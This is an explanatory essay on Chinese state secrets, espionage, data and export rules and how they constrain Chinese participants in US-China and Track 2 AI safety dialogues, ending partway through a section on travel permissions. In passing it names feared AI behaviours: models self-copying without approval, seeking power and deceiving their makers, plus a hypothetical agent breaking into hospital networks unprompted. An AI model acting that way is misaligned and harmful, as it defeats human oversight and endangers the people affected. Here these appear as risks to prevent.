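# Chinese secrecy laws and international AI safety dialogue

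## What are the AI safety dialogues with China, and what must participants be able to say?

AI safety dialogues are meetings at which people from different countries discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what governments and developers should do to prevent it. Meetings that include China matter especially because American and Chinese developers build most of the world's strongest models. Chinese participants are subject to laws that protect state secrets, restrict technology transfer and, for some people, control foreign travel. American and European participants must consider export controls and company confidentiality. How much a dialogue can achieve depends partly on what its participants may lawfully say, and therefore on who they are.

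Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers train and run them on compute, which means both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they supply. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, or behaves dangerously, for instance by deceiving its testers. Some developers, including several leading Chinese ones, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can run and test these models without asking the developer, but a developer that keeps a model on its own servers decides who may test it and how.

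### Three kinds of meeting, and who comes from China

Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part. Track 1 dialogues are between governments, like the talks on AI that American and Chinese delegations held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Track 2 dialogues involve only private experts (scientists, scholars, company staff, retired officials), who speak for themselves and commit nobody else. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among senior computer scientists, are Track 2. Track 1.5 dialogues mix serving officials with private experts, though the label is used loosely. A reasonable example is the conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025, where researchers from Chinese and American universities and companies met with staff of several governments' AI safety institutes. The hosts called it a scientific exchange, but the mix of participants fits Track 1.5.

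The Chinese scientists at these meetings come mostly from a few institutions, especially Tsinghua University in Beijing. The think-tank scholars are a wider group. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views that such scholars published around the May 2026 summit, and its list is a reasonable guide to who speaks on the subject: Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which Western analysts have long linked to the Ministry of State Security. The best-known former official is Fu Ying, once a vice minister of foreign affairs, who urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026.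 Companies appear less often. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese firm among the first sixteen to sign the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

The ministries that take part in Track 1 have changed. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side at the Geneva talks, with support from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. In 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and his trade negotiators took over the lead.

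The label "private expert" may not fit a Chinese scholar at a Track II meeting. Tsinghua and Fudan are public universities and the Academy of Social Sciences is a state institution, so the scholar may well be a state employee, with duties of confidentiality to the state that an American professor does not have to the US government.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the main channel between Chinese and Western scientists. The convenors are the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian machine-learning researcher, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the search company Baidu. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. The group met four times between October 2023 and July 2025, and the participants signed a public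 statement each time.

At the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, the participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they named five red lines that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and deceiving its makers. In Venice in September 2024, they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and developers to demonstrate safety before their models pass set capability thresholds. They also called for independent research on verification, meaning ways for one country to check another's claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked states to agree on verifiable red lines. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed the Beijing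 and Shanghai statements.

The signatories needed no unpublished information to write any of this. A professor can endorse a red line against self-copying models without revealing whether a laboratory in his own city has built one. That probably explains part of the channel's durability, but it also limits what the channel can achieve. From Venice onward, the group has asked for verification, thresholds and emergency plans, which would work only if someone disclosed facts about particular models and data centres. The signatories cannot do that on behalf of their countries, and the statements bind no one.

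### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

Governments have met less often than the scientists, and their accounts of what they agreed do not always match.

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 ended without a joint statement or project. The Americans called it candid and constructive, and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called it in-depth and professional, and objected to American controls on AI chips. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing treated the talks as one way to support a shaky bilateral relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. This difference may be one of several reasons the talks disappointed. In Lima that November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to AI Safety China, the two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

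President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths and does not mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The American side confirmed this only in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent thought talks might begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen.

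That first session was part of a trade negotiation. He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September, and the Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its closing sentence. Four days later China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That qualification explains why some later reports count sessions from September 2026 and leave out the Geneva talks. On 28 September the ministry added that He Lifeng and Bessent would lead the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

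President Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), listed the AI agreement seventh. The agreement provides for a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares this with the American text, and the substance is the same in both. However, the White House calls the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The next exchange was due "by" November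 in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

An exchange of views does not require either government to disclose anything. The US-China channel for reporting AI incidents might, but nobody has published its terms. Economic officials had talked in New York about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

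Bessent was more specific on 10 November, in a speech reported in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. According to Xinhua, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent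 AI security risks and keep AI under human control, which need not refer to armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured some minimal safeguards, but when asked what they were, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report drawing on Reuters.

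In May, Beijing formally claimed an agreement that Washington's document did not mention. In November, Washington made the more specific claim, while Beijing spoke only in general terms. Outsiders should treat an understanding as provisional if only one government has described it.

Summits aside, there is little evidence that the dialogue has held a second session. The Taiwanese outlet UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"), reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November and had held several rounds of preparation on agenda and participants. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met on the 27th, so the September meeting in New York is the only formal session of the new dialogue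 firmly on record. The dialogue's future may also depend on trade, since the same two men run both negotiations and, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

### Four kinds of information

In May, the Chinese scholars had fairly concrete ideas about what delegates would need to tell each other for the talks to be useful. Xiao Qian thought a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises based on hypothetical accidents, work on common terms, and communication about incidents. Cai Cuihong listed incident reporting, evaluation methods and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), provided that the exchange ran both ways and China did not simply submit to American review. Bessent's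 November list overlaps with theirs on testing and incidents. None of them asked for figures on compute, the most contested subject between the two governments. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

Compute matters to a safety dialogue for two reasons. It gives early notice, because developers generally need more of it to train stronger models, and it is one of the few things about AI development that an inspector could in principle count. Any agreement to limit or slow training would need such a count. The arithmetic is simple:

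$$\text{training compute} \approx \text{chips} \times \text{speed per chip} \times \text{share of that speed achieved} \times \text{time}$$

Suppose a developer trains a model for sixty days (about 5.2 million seconds) on 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. The training run uses about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, above the $10^{25}$ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A participant who informally mentions how many chips a laboratory used, and for how long, therefore lets a well-informed listener estimate the size of the training run.

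In discussing capabilities, the difference between test methods and test results is important. Methods are the tasks, the scoring rules and the effort testers put into drawing out a hidden ability. Two countries need to share them because scores from different tests are not comparable. A 20% score in Shanghai and a 60% score in London may come from equally dangerous models. Results are the scores of a named model, and the most sensitive are those of an unreleased model. The dialogue needs at least some results too. A red line against helping to build biological weapons has little effect until both sides agree which result crosses it and some developer is willing to report that result. But a result also reveals how strong a developer's model is, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The commentator Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin that the next topic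 should be what developers must do before they release a system. Delegates could then discuss obligations and procedures first and leave the scores for later.

Sharing information about military uses is meant to prevent accidents and keep armed forces from misreading each other's intentions. It may require less technical detail than the other subjects, because a commander mainly wants to know which decisions the other side reserves for humans. Bessent's phrase, "no major military operation", leaves open what counts as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or widen a war. Delegates could write such scenarios without describing real weapons.

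Incident reports are the most urgent and probably the hardest to prepare for. Xiao warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an AI agent running at a Chinese company started breaking into American hospital networks without instructions, Washington would want to know within hours that this was a failure, which model was responsible, whether the company had stopped it, and how to recognise copies of it elsewhere. Beijing would want the same from Washington if the agent were American. The first people to know would be engineers at the company, several steps away from a vice-premier or a treasury secretary. Someone would have to give them permission to share the answers before the channel could carry that information.

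## What does Chinese law forbid a participant to disclose?

No Chinese statute deals specifically with AI safety dialogues. A Chinese scientist who speaks at one has to consider general rules on state secrets, work secrets, "intelligence", espionage, important data, technology exports and trade secrets. Different agencies wrote these rules for different purposes, and one rule may restrict information that another does not. China's Criminal Law applies to Chinese citizens wherever they are, so speaking abroad carries much the same legal risk as speaking in China.

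### What counts as a state secret

The State Secrets Law dates from 1988. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, last revised it in February 2024, and the new text took effect that May. Article 2 of the Congress' English version, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines state secrets as matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests, as identified by legal procedures", which only a limited number of people may know for a given period. Sensitive information therefore becomes a state secret only if someone with the authority to classify it has followed a legal procedure.

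Article 13 lists seven categories: major policy decisions, defence and the armed forces, diplomacy and foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, state security and criminal investigation, and anything else that the national secrecy administration determines. A matter in one of these categories is a state secret if a leak could harm the country's security or interests. Almost everything that a dialogue on frontier AI might touch falls into at least one category. A red-team result belongs to science and technology, a plan for data centres to economic development, and a delegation's negotiating position to foreign affairs. The law ranks secrets by how much harm a leak would do, and the English text calls the three levels top secret, secret and confidential. Unless other rules apply, secrecy lasts at most thirty, twenty and ten years respectively.

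These categories are too broad to guide an official classifying a document, so the detail is in lists called secrecy scopes. Under Article 15, the secrecy administration writes these lists, alone or with the ministry concerned, and the Central Military Commission writes the military ones. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *Provisions on the Administration of Classification* (2025) require each list to include a catalogue stating each item's name and secrecy level, how long it stays secret, who may know it and which tier of government produces it.

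An AI researcher preparing a talk may not be able to read the catalogue that defines what is secret in her field. Article 15 requires publication only "within the relevant scope", which in practice means among the institutions that need the catalogue. The 2025 provisions add that a catalogue must be classified if its contents are themselves state secrets. A public university's secrecy office may hold the relevant catalogue, but a private company with no classified contracts may have no lawful way to see it.

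People who handle classified material should know that it is classified. Documents and equipment must carry a mark showing the level and period of secrecy, and where a mark is impossible, the classifying institution must notify the people concerned in writing. Since 2024, institutions have also been able to mark the "secret point", the exact content that is secret. The 2025 provisions require this for classified research projects wherever the point can be isolated. This should help a researcher on a partly classified project who wants to discuss the rest of it. Paraphrasing the secret part does not help her, because an institution that summarises, combines or elaborates a state secret must also classify the result, under the *Regulations for the Implementation of the Law on Guarding State Secrets*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2024.

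### What happens when nobody is sure

New AI capabilities will often fall outside lists that officials drafted before the capabilities existed. In such cases, the legal principle is to protect the information first and ask afterwards whether it is secret.

Only central, provincial and city-level government bodies can classify something from scratch, although they can delegate this power. A university may ask for it if it regularly produces state secrets, which the 2025 provisions define as producing an average of at least six a year over three years. Under Article 17 of the law, an institution that has produced something it thinks a higher body should classify must protect it at once and then report upwards.

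The implementing regulations add a timetable for matters that seem to meet the legal definition of a state secret but appear on no list. The institution proposes a secrecy level, starts protecting the information, and reports it within ten working days. The national or provincial secrecy administration then has ten working days to decide, so the process can take four weeks. If institutions disagree about a matter that one of them has already classified, they must protect it at the highest proposed level until the dispute is settled.

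A delegate who is unsure whether she may answer a question at a conference has to decline, because she cannot get a ruling on the spot. Only her institution can request one, after she returns home. Article 25 gives the national and provincial secrecy administrations the power to settle doubts raised by "organs and units", meaning state bodies and institutions that handle state secrets, but it contains no procedure for individuals. If someone later accuses her of a leak, the same administrations appraise the information for investigators or prosecutors. Under the implementing regulations, the appraisal covers "state secrets and intelligence" together and must be finished within thirty days, which the administrations can extend by another thirty.

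Article 29 prohibits bringing state secrets into private contacts and correspondence, which covers conversations at coffee breaks and dinners and messages in chat groups that participants set up after the meeting. Article 28 forbids anyone to take a document or storage device containing state secrets out of the country without approval, so a participant can break the law by carrying such a file abroad on a laptop, even without opening it.

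Article 47 probably affects candour more than outsiders realise. It requires any citizen who discovers that a state secret has leaked, or may have leaked, to act immediately to limit the damage and report it. If a Chinese delegate discloses a state secret, or seems to, her compatriots in the room are therefore legally required to report her. The institution that receives the report then has twenty-four hours to inform the secrecy administration and its own superiors. Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) notes that people who report leaks promptly can receive commendations and rewards.

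### Combined data and lawful disclosure

Article 36, added in 2024, covers data that are harmless separately but become secret when combined. For example, one data centre's electricity consumption may reveal little, but figures for every large data centre in the country would let an analyst estimate national compute. If combined data reach "a certain precision or scale" and meet the legal definition, but no list covers them, the 2025 provisions require the institution to protect them first and refer the matter to the ministry responsible for the field. *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, a client briefing from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, treats this as a new duty for institutions that handle the data. It is unclear how the rule applies to a scholar who builds a table entirely from public sources. The 2025 provisions forbid anyone to classify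 information that is already lawfully public, but they do not explain whether a compilation of such information counts as public.

The law does allow an institution to give state secrets to foreigners, but the rules for doing so changed in 2024. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* sets the 2010 and 2024 texts side by side. Under the 2010 text, an institution that needed to provide a state secret during foreign exchange or cooperation had to get approval from the relevant department of the central or provincial government and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. Article 37 of the 2024 law mentions neither step and refers instead to "relevant state provisions". It also covers foreign organisations' establishments inside China, which the 2010 text did not mention.

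The implementing regulations, issued five months later, limited this change by requiring a review and assessment, a confidentiality agreement and continuing supervision of the recipient. In principle, two governments could use this route for an AI incident channel, since a state agency could clear certain facts in advance and its foreign counterpart could sign the agreement. The route is poorly suited to a Track II meeting of scientists who intend to publish a joint statement, and a professor cannot use it on her own.

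### Science and technology secrets, and work secrets

Research has its own secrecy rules, the *Provisions on Secrecy in Science and Technology*, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and the secrecy administration issued in November 2015, replacing a 1995 version. They appear still to be in force, although they predate both the revised law and the current generation of AI. They apply the general definition of a state secret to science plans, programmes, projects and results, and they cover individuals as well as institutions.

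The provisions matter for AI mainly because of the harms they treat as grounds for secrecy. Institutions should classify scientific matters whose leak could weaken defence or public order, reduce China's international competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term economic and social development, or damage the country's reputation, rights or foreign relations. Competitiveness is a much wider concern than security in the ordinary sense, so a training method that makes a model cheaper to build could be classified. At least in theory, so could a test result that makes a leading Chinese model look unsafe, since it might damage the country's reputation.

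The *Secrecy Reminder System for Foreign Science and Technology Exchange*, a companion set of rules that Southwest Jiaotong University in Chengdu posts for its researchers, defines exchange very broadly. It covers lectures, training, academic conferences, swaps of papers, site visits, joint research and consulting, whether in China or abroad, so an AI safety workshop in Shanghai with two foreign guests would count. The subjects that call for a reminder include research strategies, project budgets, key equipment, and scientific results and their uses.

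Work secrets rank below state secrets. Article 64 of the 2024 law covers matters that an institution produces or acquires in performing its functions and that are not state secrets, but whose leak would have "certain adverse effects". The October 2023 draft was more specific about the harm, referring to obstructing the institution's work or damaging national security or the public interest. The final law leaves the details to separate rules. Under the implementing regulations, each central ministry defines the work secrets of its own field, and officials who leak them face disciplinary sanctions in serious cases.

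In an AI dialogue, the likely work secrets are a regulator's unpublished evaluation plan, internal comments on a draft standard, or the agenda that a delegation prepared for the next round of talks. Work secrets can also include information that an agency acquires from others. If a company gives a regulator confidential test results, they may become a work secret for the regulator's staff, even though the company could still publish them.

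### "Intelligence" and espionage

Article 111 of the Criminal Law, the most serious criminal provision, punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or unlawfully provides "state secrets or intelligence" for a foreign organisation or person. Unlike the rules so far, it can apply even if nobody has classified the information and no institution treats it as its own.

The Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" (*qingbao*) in a January 2001 interpretation as matters that bear on national security and interests and that either have not yet been made public or should not be public under the relevant rules. Information can meet this definition without being marked secret, appearing on a list or being classified by an official. A leak does not necessarily make information free to discuss, because a matter that should not be public can remain intelligence after it has appeared on a foreign website.

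Under the same interpretation, a court can convict people of providing state secrets over unmarked material if they knew, or should have known, that it bore on national security and interests. Sentences depend largely on classification. Providing one confidential item, or intelligence, generally counts as a lighter case, with up to five years in prison. One secret item, or three confidential ones, carries five to ten years. One top-secret item, or three secret ones, carries ten years to life, and the most extreme cases can carry the death penalty. Providing intelligence can also bring the longer prison terms if the court finds that its disclosure did serious harm.

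Article 111 concerns deliberate conduct, so an accidental remark is unlikely to fall under it. However, Article 398 punishes serious leaks of state secrets, whether intentional or negligent, with up to three years in prison, or three to seven years in especially serious cases. It covers only state secrets, so a careless disclosure of intelligence that is not a state secret appears to fall under neither article.

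The Counter-Espionage Law, in the version that took effect in July 2023, goes further than either. Its definition of espionage includes providing state secrets, intelligence, or "other documents, data, materials or items" that relate to national security and interests. The Criminal Law does not use that last phrase, so providing information that falls only within it should lead to administrative penalties and not to a trial. The definition also requires a foreign party that carries out, directs or funds the activity, or with which a Chinese person colludes. This requirement protects a participant in an international dialogue less than an ordinary leaker, because a foreign organisation has usually issued the invitation and may have paid for the flight. A prosecutor would still have to show collusion in obtaining or providing the information, not merely attendance at a conference.

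### Data, technology and trade secrets

Other rules matter more when participants exchange files than when they talk. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, important data are data whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Sending them abroad requires a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. This could make it harder to share evaluation logs, particularly if the tests involved biology or critical infrastructure. Under rules the regulator issued in March 2024, a company need not treat its data as important when deciding whether to apply for the assessment, unless a ministry or region has notified it that the data are important or has published a description that covers them.

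The Commerce and Science Ministries' *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) lists technologies that nobody may export and technologies that need an export licence. Technology with both civilian and military uses falls under the separate export control system. The ministries may restrict a technology to protect national security, the public interest, public morals or human health, among other reasons. A 2020 revision had already required licences to export some AI technologies, including speech recognition and the kind of personalised recommendation TikTok depends on.

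Under the technology export regulations, an export can take place through trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation", so joint research could count. The Export Control Law of 2020 also covers Chinese citizens who provide controlled items to foreigners, even if nothing crosses a border. A speaker who describes the purpose of a safety test is probably not exporting anything, but one who hands over the model's parameters, the training code and instructions for using them may be. Chinese companies regularly publish open-weight models, which is a transfer on a much larger scale. This suggests that the authorities do not treat general-purpose language models as controlled technology by default.

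Trade secrets differ from the rest because the owner can waive protection. They are commercial information, technical or otherwise, that is not publicly known, has commercial value and is subject to protective measures by its owner. The State Administration for Market Regulation's new *Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2026), issued in February and in force since 1 June, apply to individuals as well as companies. They encourage businesses to build internal controls suited to their industry, and a company that does so will place more documents and employees under explicit confidentiality duties. They also generally assign cases about technical secrets to market regulators at city level or above. Since 2021, the Criminal Law has made it a distinct crime to provide trade secrets unlawfully to foreigners, with heavier penalties than for ordinary theft of trade secrets.

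The penalties vary enormously, as does the answer to a speaker's most practical question, which is whom to ask.

| Rule | Who can permit disclosure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | The institution, through the Article 37 procedure | Disciplinary sanctions and loss of any illegal gains; prosecution if the act is a crime |
| Criminal Law, Article 111 (state secrets or intelligence to foreigners) | For state secrets, as above; for intelligence, the secrecy law and its regulations contain no procedure | Up to 5 years in lighter cases, normally 5 to 10, up to life in especially serious ones, and death in extreme ones |
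| Criminal Law, Article 398 (serious leaks of state secrets, including by negligence) | As for the State Secrets Law | Up to 3 years, or 3 to 7 in especially serious cases |
| Work secret rules | The state body concerned | Disciplinary sanctions in serious cases |
| Counter-Espionage Law, where the act is not a crime | No procedure for "other documents, data" | Warning, up to 15 days' detention, and a fine that starts at up to 50,000 yuan and rises with illegal gains |
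| Important data | Cyberspace Administration, after a security assessment | Up to 10 million yuan for an organisation and 1 million for a responsible individual |
| Export Control Law | Commerce Ministry, by licence | Up to 5 million yuan, or up to ten times the value of the business if that is large |
| Trade secret rules | The owner | Fines of up to 5 million yuan; up to 5 years in prison for providing them to foreigners, and more in serious cases |

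Before any of these limits apply, some participants need approval to travel, and a public institution must check information before releasing it. Completing both steps gives a participant better evidence of good faith but does not change what counts as a secret.

### An ordered test

A cautious speaker could ask the following questions before disclosing any piece of information. No statute sets this order, and a Chinese lawyer might choose a different one.

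1. Has somebody already lawfully published exactly this information? If so, the speaker can repeat it.
2. Does it carry a secrecy mark, or does it summarise, combine or elaborate something that does? If so, she cannot disclose it, and only her institution can seek permission.
3. Is it unmarked, but of a kind that her institution might have to classify? If so, the institution must protect it and ask, and she must wait.
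4. Did a state body produce it or receive it in the course of its work? If so, she needs that body's consent.
5. Is it unpublished, and could an official plausibly connect it to national security or interests? If so, it may be intelligence, and she has no official way to find out in advance.
6. Would she be handing over data or technology as well as talking? If so, she should check whether a security assessment or an export licence is necessary.
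7. Does it belong to a company? If so, she needs the company's permission.

The order of the questions matters because permission at one step does not remove a problem at an earlier one. A chief executive can waive a trade secret but cannot authorise an employee to give foreigners intelligence. The fifth question is the difficult one because, unlike the others, it has no identifiable person who could answer it.

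Suppose a Chinese company has released a technical report in which its model scores 71% on a public mathematics test, and a company researcher repeats the figure at a workshop in London. She can do this. The 2025 provisions forbid anyone to classify a matter that is already lawfully public. The company chose to publish the score, so it is no longer a trade secret, and it does not meet the definition of intelligence. She takes a risk if she adds that an unreleased version scored 84% or that the training run took a fifth of the expected time. Neither fact was in the report, so each has to be assessed separately. A careful speaker would bring the published report and answer from it.

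The unpublished red-team result is much harder. Suppose that a laboratory at a public university, with a government grant, tests an unreleased Chinese model and finds that it gives useful help with making a pathogen in 30% of attempts. Foreign scientists would want to know this, but a participant could not justify disclosing it by saying that it is already public. If the grant belongs to a classified project, the result may already be a state secret. Otherwise, the laboratory may still conclude that a leak would harm security or competitiveness, in which case it must protect the result and report it to higher authorities. If the laboratory did the work for a regulator, the result is probably that regulator's work secret.

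Suppose the secrecy administration decides that the result is not a state secret. The result is still unpublished and concerns both biological weapons and the strength of a Chinese model, so it fits the court's definition of intelligence fairly well. It is probably also the model developer's trade secret. A researcher who disclosed it without written clearance would take a serious personal risk. She could safely describe the testing method if the laboratory had already published it, which is one practical reason participants in dialogues find it easier to exchange methods than results.

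The chip count is a subtler case. Suppose an engineer at a private company knows that the company trained its latest model on 8,000 chips. If the company has no classified contracts, probably nobody has classified the figure, and the 2025 provisions do not allow anyone to classify a trade secret. The figure is also not a work secret unless it came from a government body. So the obvious obstacle for the engineer is the company, which can give permission to disclose it.

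Intelligence is a less obvious obstacle. While the two governments are fighting over access to chips, an official could argue that the number of chips a leading developer holds bears on national interests. One company's figure, approved for release by its management, seems a weak basis for a prosecution. The case is stronger if the engineer knows the figures for five companies, or explains where the chips came from. The rules on combined data may then be relevant too, because a table covering most of the industry would have value that a single number lacks.

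### Elastic law, or narrower than foreigners fear?

Foreign lawyers have tended to see the vagueness of these rules as useful to the state. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), from another American firm, argues that the revised law kept the old, broad definition of a state secret and that the remaining ambiguity gives the government discretion over whom to prosecute. The text supports this, since Article 13 includes a residual category, the lists may be secret, and the authorities can decide after the event whether information is secret. The Counter-Espionage Law adds "other documents, data" without defining them.

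In *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, an essay on the Geopolitechs site, Geotechnopolit thinks that foreigners have exaggerated the risks. On this account, most of the 2024 changes update the law for digital technology or clarify existing practice. The 2014 regulations already contained the investigative powers that alarmed foreign businesses, and a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep work secrets. Geotechnopolit compares work secrets with the American category of Controlled Unclassified Information, which restricts sensitive material that is not classified. Geotechnopolit adds that the revised law requires secrecy lists to be "necessary and reasonable", and that its vague wording on work secrets probably reflects a habit of leaving details to later regulations. Geotechnopolit concedes, however, that the concept of work secrets created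 a more ambiguous area, and that concern was understandable after China's investigations of consulting firms.

The 2025 classification provisions, issued after that essay, strengthen its case. They direct institutions to classify as little and as precisely as possible. Institutions may not classify anything that is already lawfully public, needs wide public knowledge or participation, or is a work secret, trade secret or private matter. Officials can face discipline for classifying too much as well as too little. The legal category of state secrets is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests, and I expect a well-advised Chinese scientist would feel fairly secure discussing published work.

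That reassurance is of limited use to the people who attend AI safety dialogues. Geotechnopolit mainly argues that the new duties fall on government staff and related institutions and leave foreign companies alone. Morrison Foerster likewise concludes that the revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. Many Chinese participants are state employees, so they are much closer to those the law targets than a foreign businessman is, as is a professor who advises a ministry on AI evaluations.

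Officials also have an incentive to classify too much. They may be prosecuted for letting a secret out, but they face discipline for overclassifying only if serious consequences follow, and it seems unlikely that anyone would complain that a conference paper left out too much. Precise rules may therefore produce less openness than their wording suggests.

The uncertainty about what a participant may disclose comes mostly from outside the State Secrets Law, from the term "intelligence" and from the phrase "other documents, data" in the Counter-Espionage Law. Neither the 2024 revision nor the 2025 provisions did much to reduce it.

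Two cases from other fields show how this can work in practice. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a database on Chinese oil wells to his employer, an American consultancy. His supporters said the authorities had classified the data only after the sale. In May 2023, Chinese state television reported that a court had sentenced a senior researcher at a state-owned company to six years in prison for providing state secrets and intelligence to foreign clients. He had advised them through Capvision, a consultancy that arranges paid conversations with experts.

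Neither case involved a scientific dialogue, and both involved money, which makes prosecution easier. An unpaid discussion of AI risk that the participant's university has approved is a much less likely target. But the Capvision case shows that talking to foreigners can be enough for a prosecution, even if no document is stolen. Chinese courts hear state secrets cases in closed session, and the authorities choose which ones to publicise. The other people at an AI safety meeting might never learn of a prosecution over it, so the lack of a well-known case would be weak evidence that the risk is small.

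## Who needs permission to travel, speak or publish?

Suppose the organisers of an AI safety workshop in London invite three people from China: a machine learning professor at a state university, a safety researcher at a private AI company, and a retired technology policy official. None of them plans to disclose anything secret. Each needs different permissions, and outsiders cannot say with confidence which ones the company researcher needs.

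Order No. 841, a State Council regulation on leaving and entering China, took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 3, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), makes anyone who writes an invitation letter for a traveller responsible for its accuracy. It also lets the immigration authorities stop a traveller who gives a false reason for the trip. If an organiser describes a meeting with foreign officials as an academic conference to make approval easier, the guest could be stopped at the airport.

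### The professor's trip

The professor is a state employee, so she needs her university's permission for a work trip whatever she studies. Any other restrictions depend largely on whether she holds a secret-related post, meaning one with access to state secrets.

Article 43 of the State Secrets Law divides the holders of such posts into core, important and general secret-related personnel, according to how much secret material the post involves. Fame and field do not matter as such. Of two professors on the same corridor, one may work only on open grants and have no secrecy grade, while the other has one because of a single classified project. (Universities with close ties to the defence industry have many more such posts.)

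The institution decides which posts are secret-related. The Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, a state research institute, uses a form that records each post's grade and the basis for it. The department, the personnel office, the secrecy office, the secrecy director and the head of the institute's secrecy committee all sign it. Under the 2024 implementing regulations, the institution must also vet candidates before appointing them and recheck them periodically. Former employers and universities have to cooperate, and the police or state security agencies can help on request. People appointed to these posts sign a secrecy pledge, so a professor in one should know that it is secret-related.

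Graduate students can be secret-related too. National rules from 2016 cover students who work directly on classified research or handle a significant amount of secret material. These students normally see only the lowest level of secrets, and their university must approve access to anything higher. A student who ran an invited professor's experiments might therefore not be free to travel, even if the professor is.

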